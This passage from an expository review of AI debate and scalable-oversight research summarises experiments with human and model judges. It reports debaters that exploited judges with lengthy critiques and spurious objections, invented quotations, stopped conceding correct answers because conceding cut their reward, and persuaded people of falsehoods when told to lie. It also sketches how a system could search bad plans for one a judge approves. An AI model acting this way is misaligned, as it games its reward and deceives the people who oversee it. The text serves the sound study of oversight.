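Debate worked only when Bob's critiques had to be between 50 and 150 words long. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

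Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Wells and colleagues' use of easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training.

They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before voting and had to keep its answer under fifty words. Solutions with a critique then held up better than solutions alone. Letting Alice reply to Bob helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a critique alone. More debate improved the training signal even though the arguments were often bad and neither side argued honestly. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice used capital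 letters and accusations in her replies.

The reward also shaped behavior more than the instructions did. In most runs, the researchers told Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered his reward. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend. The researchers call this a mild test, since a system that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one that had simply been told to lie.

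Kenton and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to subjective tasks. A judge can resist a persuasive critic by checking a mathematical argument against an objective standard, but a question about values may have no such standard, which could make flattering or merely plausible arguments much harder to resist. The judge and the players were also similar models, whereas a person supervising a far more capable AI might make quite different mistakes. The experiment therefore offers limited reassurance about siren worlds, where the judge's values are part of what the builder exploits.

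### Whether the explanation matches the reasoning

A judge who reads a sound explanation may still not know how the system reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone check that a solution is correct, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned. A solution can have either without the other, and they argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. Their argument is reasonable for mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it.

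Checking only the solution is less reasonable when the judge also needs to know what the system is trying to do. Suppose an AI recommends a bus route because the route benefits a contractor, then defends it with accurate figures on journey times. The judge could verify every figure without learning the real reason for the choice. Training for legibility would not expose that reason, because the verifier checks only the solution. The translator that Kim and Lee trained kept the solver's final answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but they did not measure whether it preserved the solver's reasoning.

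The players in the DeepMind experiment reasoned in private before writing for the judge. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she sometimes revealed this early in training with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A judge cannot count on such slips. The reward depended on whether the judge accepted the final answer, not on whether the explanation was candid. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy scores also count correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

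In a further test, they found that Bob learned to tell whether a solution was correct more easily than he learned to convince the judge. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

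## Experiments with human and machine judges

Adding a second system for a debate is worthwhile only if a judge who hears both sides does better than one who questions Alice alone. OpenAI had used its physics debates to look for weaknesses in the rules. Later trials measured how often judges were right, using questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The results conflict, mainly because the trials differed in what the judge could see, how capable she was, and how often the lone advocate had to defend a falsehood.

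### Judges who could not read the story

Most of the early trials used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. Someone who searches the story for a minute usually can't find the answer. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debates on these questions in two papers, one with a single turn per side and one with two. According to Carro and colleagues, who review this work, the short debates did not improve the accuracy of judges who lacked full access to the story.

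Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates in which the judge took part. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, co-author Bowman (2023) explains that they hired members of New York University's competitive debating team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. The debaters read the whole story, but the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. In the later stages, judges answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points more than with a single consultant. The debates were also 68 per cent as long as the consultancies, because a judge with one consultant had to ask about everything she might be missing.

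Bowman found the result both reassuring and worrying. After months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues add that many of the mistakes in these consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can prevent this by quoting the missing passage. The benefit of debate may therefore have come largely from access to the text. Bowman pointed out that in a long enough debate the two sides would quote the entire story, and the judge could read it and ignore their arguments.

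In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again hid the story from the judges but used language models as debaters. They ran each debate twice, swapping the order of the answers, so that favouring the first answer would not improve a judge's score. Debate helped both people and weaker models judge correctly, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further.

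*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. On these tasks the judge was a weaker model that could see all the material. Debate still did better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question itself. Debate could also make the judge less accurate, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model.

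### Missing information and missing ability

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, and one true quotation may be all she needs. If she can see a whole program but can't tell whether it works, she lacks ability and needs an argument she can follow and check. The trials with hidden stories mostly tested whether debate supplies information. Anyone deciding whether to approve a whole future would lack both information and ability, and more information would not help her with the parts she could not understand.

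In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges whose only disadvantage was ability. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model, which saw the full problem and the proposed answer, judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the model that had produced the answer defended it. In debate, an equally strong critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view.

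The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2 per cent | +14.0 points |
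| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0 per cent | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0 per cent | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 per cent | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8 per cent | +15.7 points |

The three large gains came mostly from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. A supervisor deciding whether to approve a plan would want this kind of improvement. But the size of the gain can depend on the prompt. In programming, it shrank from 14 points to about 7 when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

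In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's objection without testing whether it was correct. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. They had only five pairings, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so they could not fully rule out general ability as the explanation.

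Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, likewise found no advantage in letting Alice reply to Bob unless they weakened the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael also trained debaters and report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges did nearly as well when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were not really refuting each other or the judge did not benefit from their refutations.

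The theoretical case for debate rests on long exchanges, but judges in these trials gained mainly from hearing a second opinion. Two independent reports could also provide that.

Dividing an argument among several people has not overcome the limits of judges' ability either. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

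### How often the lone advocate is wrong

The results for consultancy depend heavily on how often the consultant defends the truth. Let p be that proportion, a the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right, and r her accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Her overall accuracy is then

pa + (1 − p)r

A judge who always believes the consultant has a = 1 and r = 0, so her accuracy is p. Most experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so this judge scores 50 per cent however much the consultant knows. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model defend the answer it had chosen.

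*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with consultancy. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims, such as that home-made cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the judge could question either. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer. The AI systems could cite scientific sources in both formats, and each format produced 448 usable sessions.

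Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The consultancy average hides two large, opposite effects. Accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent when the consultant defended the truth and fell from 61 to 37 per cent when it defended a falsehood.

If people kept responding in the same way, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70 per cent of the time:

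0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70, so p ≈ 0.70

A good chatbot may well be right more often than that about claims of this kind, and a person who wants accurate answers might then do better with one adviser than with a staged debate. But a supervisor needs protection in the cases where the system is wrong, and in those cases talking to the consultant left people much worse off than if they had relied on their first impressions.

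Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges by roughly seven points each. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

The judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between how confident someone is and whether she is right. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50 per cent.

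### Separating persuasion from prior knowledge

A judge may be accurate after a debate only because she already knew the answer. Carro and colleagues controlled for this in a 2026 study that used ten scientific and technological developments as topics, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound, and kept the numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs roughly equal. Each person then chose between two specific statements, saw a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

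The specific statements followed from the general beliefs. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up. According to the researchers, the true statement was that the country banned such flights. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The consultant defended each statement equally often.

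| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3 per cent | 51.3 per cent |
| Accuracy after | 57.6 per cent | 48.8 per cent |
| Initially wrong, then corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Initially right, then misled | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 per cent | 57 → 73 per cent |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the group started below 50 per cent, so guessing at random would also have improved its score. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. Guessing would have misled about half of those who were initially right, whereas debate misled only about one in ten and corrected more than a third of those who were initially wrong. Consultants changed people's minds about equally often in either direction but made them much more confident.

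The nine-point difference in final accuracy is less conclusive, because a gap of that size between groups of 92 and 80 people could easily arise by chance. After debate, accuracy among those who began with the wrong general belief rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most of them still chose the false statement. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

Carro and colleagues asked another group the final question about a different aspect of the same topic, to see whether people had revised their wider beliefs. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent, close to the result when the question stayed the same, but not significantly better than chance.

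Combining judges' verdicts looked promising. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Giving more weight to confident votes raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Live discussion among judges after a debate barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards.

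### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models that had received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 per cent | 96.0 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 per cent | 91.3 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 per cent | 84.9 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 per cent | 79.0 per cent |
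| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 per cent | 90.4 per cent |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 per cent | 47.5 per cent |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, is therefore too sweeping. Most of these models had probably already learned the facts from their training data, so they had little to gain from debate. By contrast, the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues started near chance because they had not seen the story.

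Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate when its belief was true, but lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent when its belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent. It is hard to know what these figures measure, because each model was told to answer authentically from its assigned point of view but to revise that view if the debate gave it good reason. A model that kept a false belief may only have been playing its assigned role.

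Panels of identical models were also more likely to talk a lone correct judge out of the right answer than to correct a lone mistaken one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in being right gave in 25.8 per cent of the time, while a judge who was alone in being wrong accepted the correction 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the rates were 18.7 and 25.8 per cent respectively. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. This fits the theoretical point that judges' shared errors do not average out.

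### Letting the advocates agree

Debaters have to keep defending their answers even after hearing a convincing reply. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In its protocol, two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. Each can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

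Jiang and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions from graduate-level science and other expert fields. They kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the judge decides | Average accuracy |
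|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6 per cent |
| After a debate | 49.2 per cent |
| After two separate consultancies | 57.0 per cent |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1 per cent |

On every question one of the two consultants was right, so a judge who chose between them by coin toss would have scored 50 per cent. Debate therefore did not help these judges decide whom to believe. Disagreement resolution did better, but the stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6 per cent of the time. A judge who knew which model was stronger could have beaten every protocol by always following it.

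The judge also rarely had to choose between answers, because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases. It accepted their shared answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Accuracy on these questions was about 38 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent when the judge read two separate cases.

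Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest model would threaten debate and their own protocol, disagreement resolution, to a similar degree. That seems to understate the risk to disagreement resolution. In a debate, Bob has a reason to expose Alice's lie, but in disagreement resolution she only needs to persuade him, and the judge will almost certainly agree with them. The protocol may be a good way to get better answers from honest models, but we can learn little from its results about supervising a model that might not be honest.

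### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Results about opinions or donations are weak evidence about how well people judge whether answers are true. Someone who changes her mind about a tax or gives money to a charity has not necessarily made a mistake, since there is no correct answer to compare her choice with. Usually nobody is arguing the other side, either. A judge wants a system with a true answer to convince her, so persuasion is not a problem in itself. But her conviction is evidence only if true claims convince her more often than false ones, and the same applies when a siren world resolves her doubts.

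Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often people accept true and false claims. They gave 123 students 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had each student discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. On the last question, the model argued against the student's answer, whether it was right or wrong. It convinced 76 per cent of students when it argued for the truth and 82 per cent when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students' accuracy went from 51 per cent before the conversation to 47 per cent after it.

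These figures are probably close to a worst case for a single conversation. The researchers picked the question each student was least sure about and told the model to be as persuasive as possible, even if it had to lie. Across four experiments, they found that the truth had an advantage only when people started out very confident.

People learned to distrust a bad adviser if they found out the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently helpful model 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time over the four experiments. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent of the time. They were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. Students whose adviser had misled them on purpose thought honest error was about as likely an explanation as deliberate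 deception.

A supervisor will seldom get this kind of feedback on the questions that matter most to her. Bowman's plan was to train judges thoroughly on questions with known answers, then have them judge harder and less familiar ones. He called it an open question whether their skill would carry over, and worried that people might have blind spots that no amount of training would remove.

### Larger gaps between judge and system

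The systems in these trials were only moderately more capable than their judges, and a few researchers have tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), compared four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over back doors hidden in code, and war games. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

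1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap, but it succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

One response is to proceed in stages, with a trusted weak system supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are safer, but more of them are needed. If each step of 100 points succeeded 95 per cent of the time, four steps would all succeed about 81 per cent of the time. The estimates also come from games with clear winners, while a decision such as approving a city's transit plan has no comparable score.

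No experiment described here tests a judge who faces a far more capable system that is choosing among whole plans. Such an experiment would be difficult to run because researchers usually give the judge a task that is too hard for her but not for an expert, then check her verdict against the expert's answer. If the system were far more capable than every expert, nobody could check the verdict.

The researchers also chose what the judge had to decide, or took it from a fixed set of questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that because their debaters defended assigned statements, the results describe average claims and not the ones a system would choose to exploit the judge. The difference could be very large. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 30 per cent of bad plans after a debate, which is about the error rate in the COVID-19 study. If a system can prepare ten bad plans and predict her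 verdict on each, and her mistakes are independent, it has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one she would approve.
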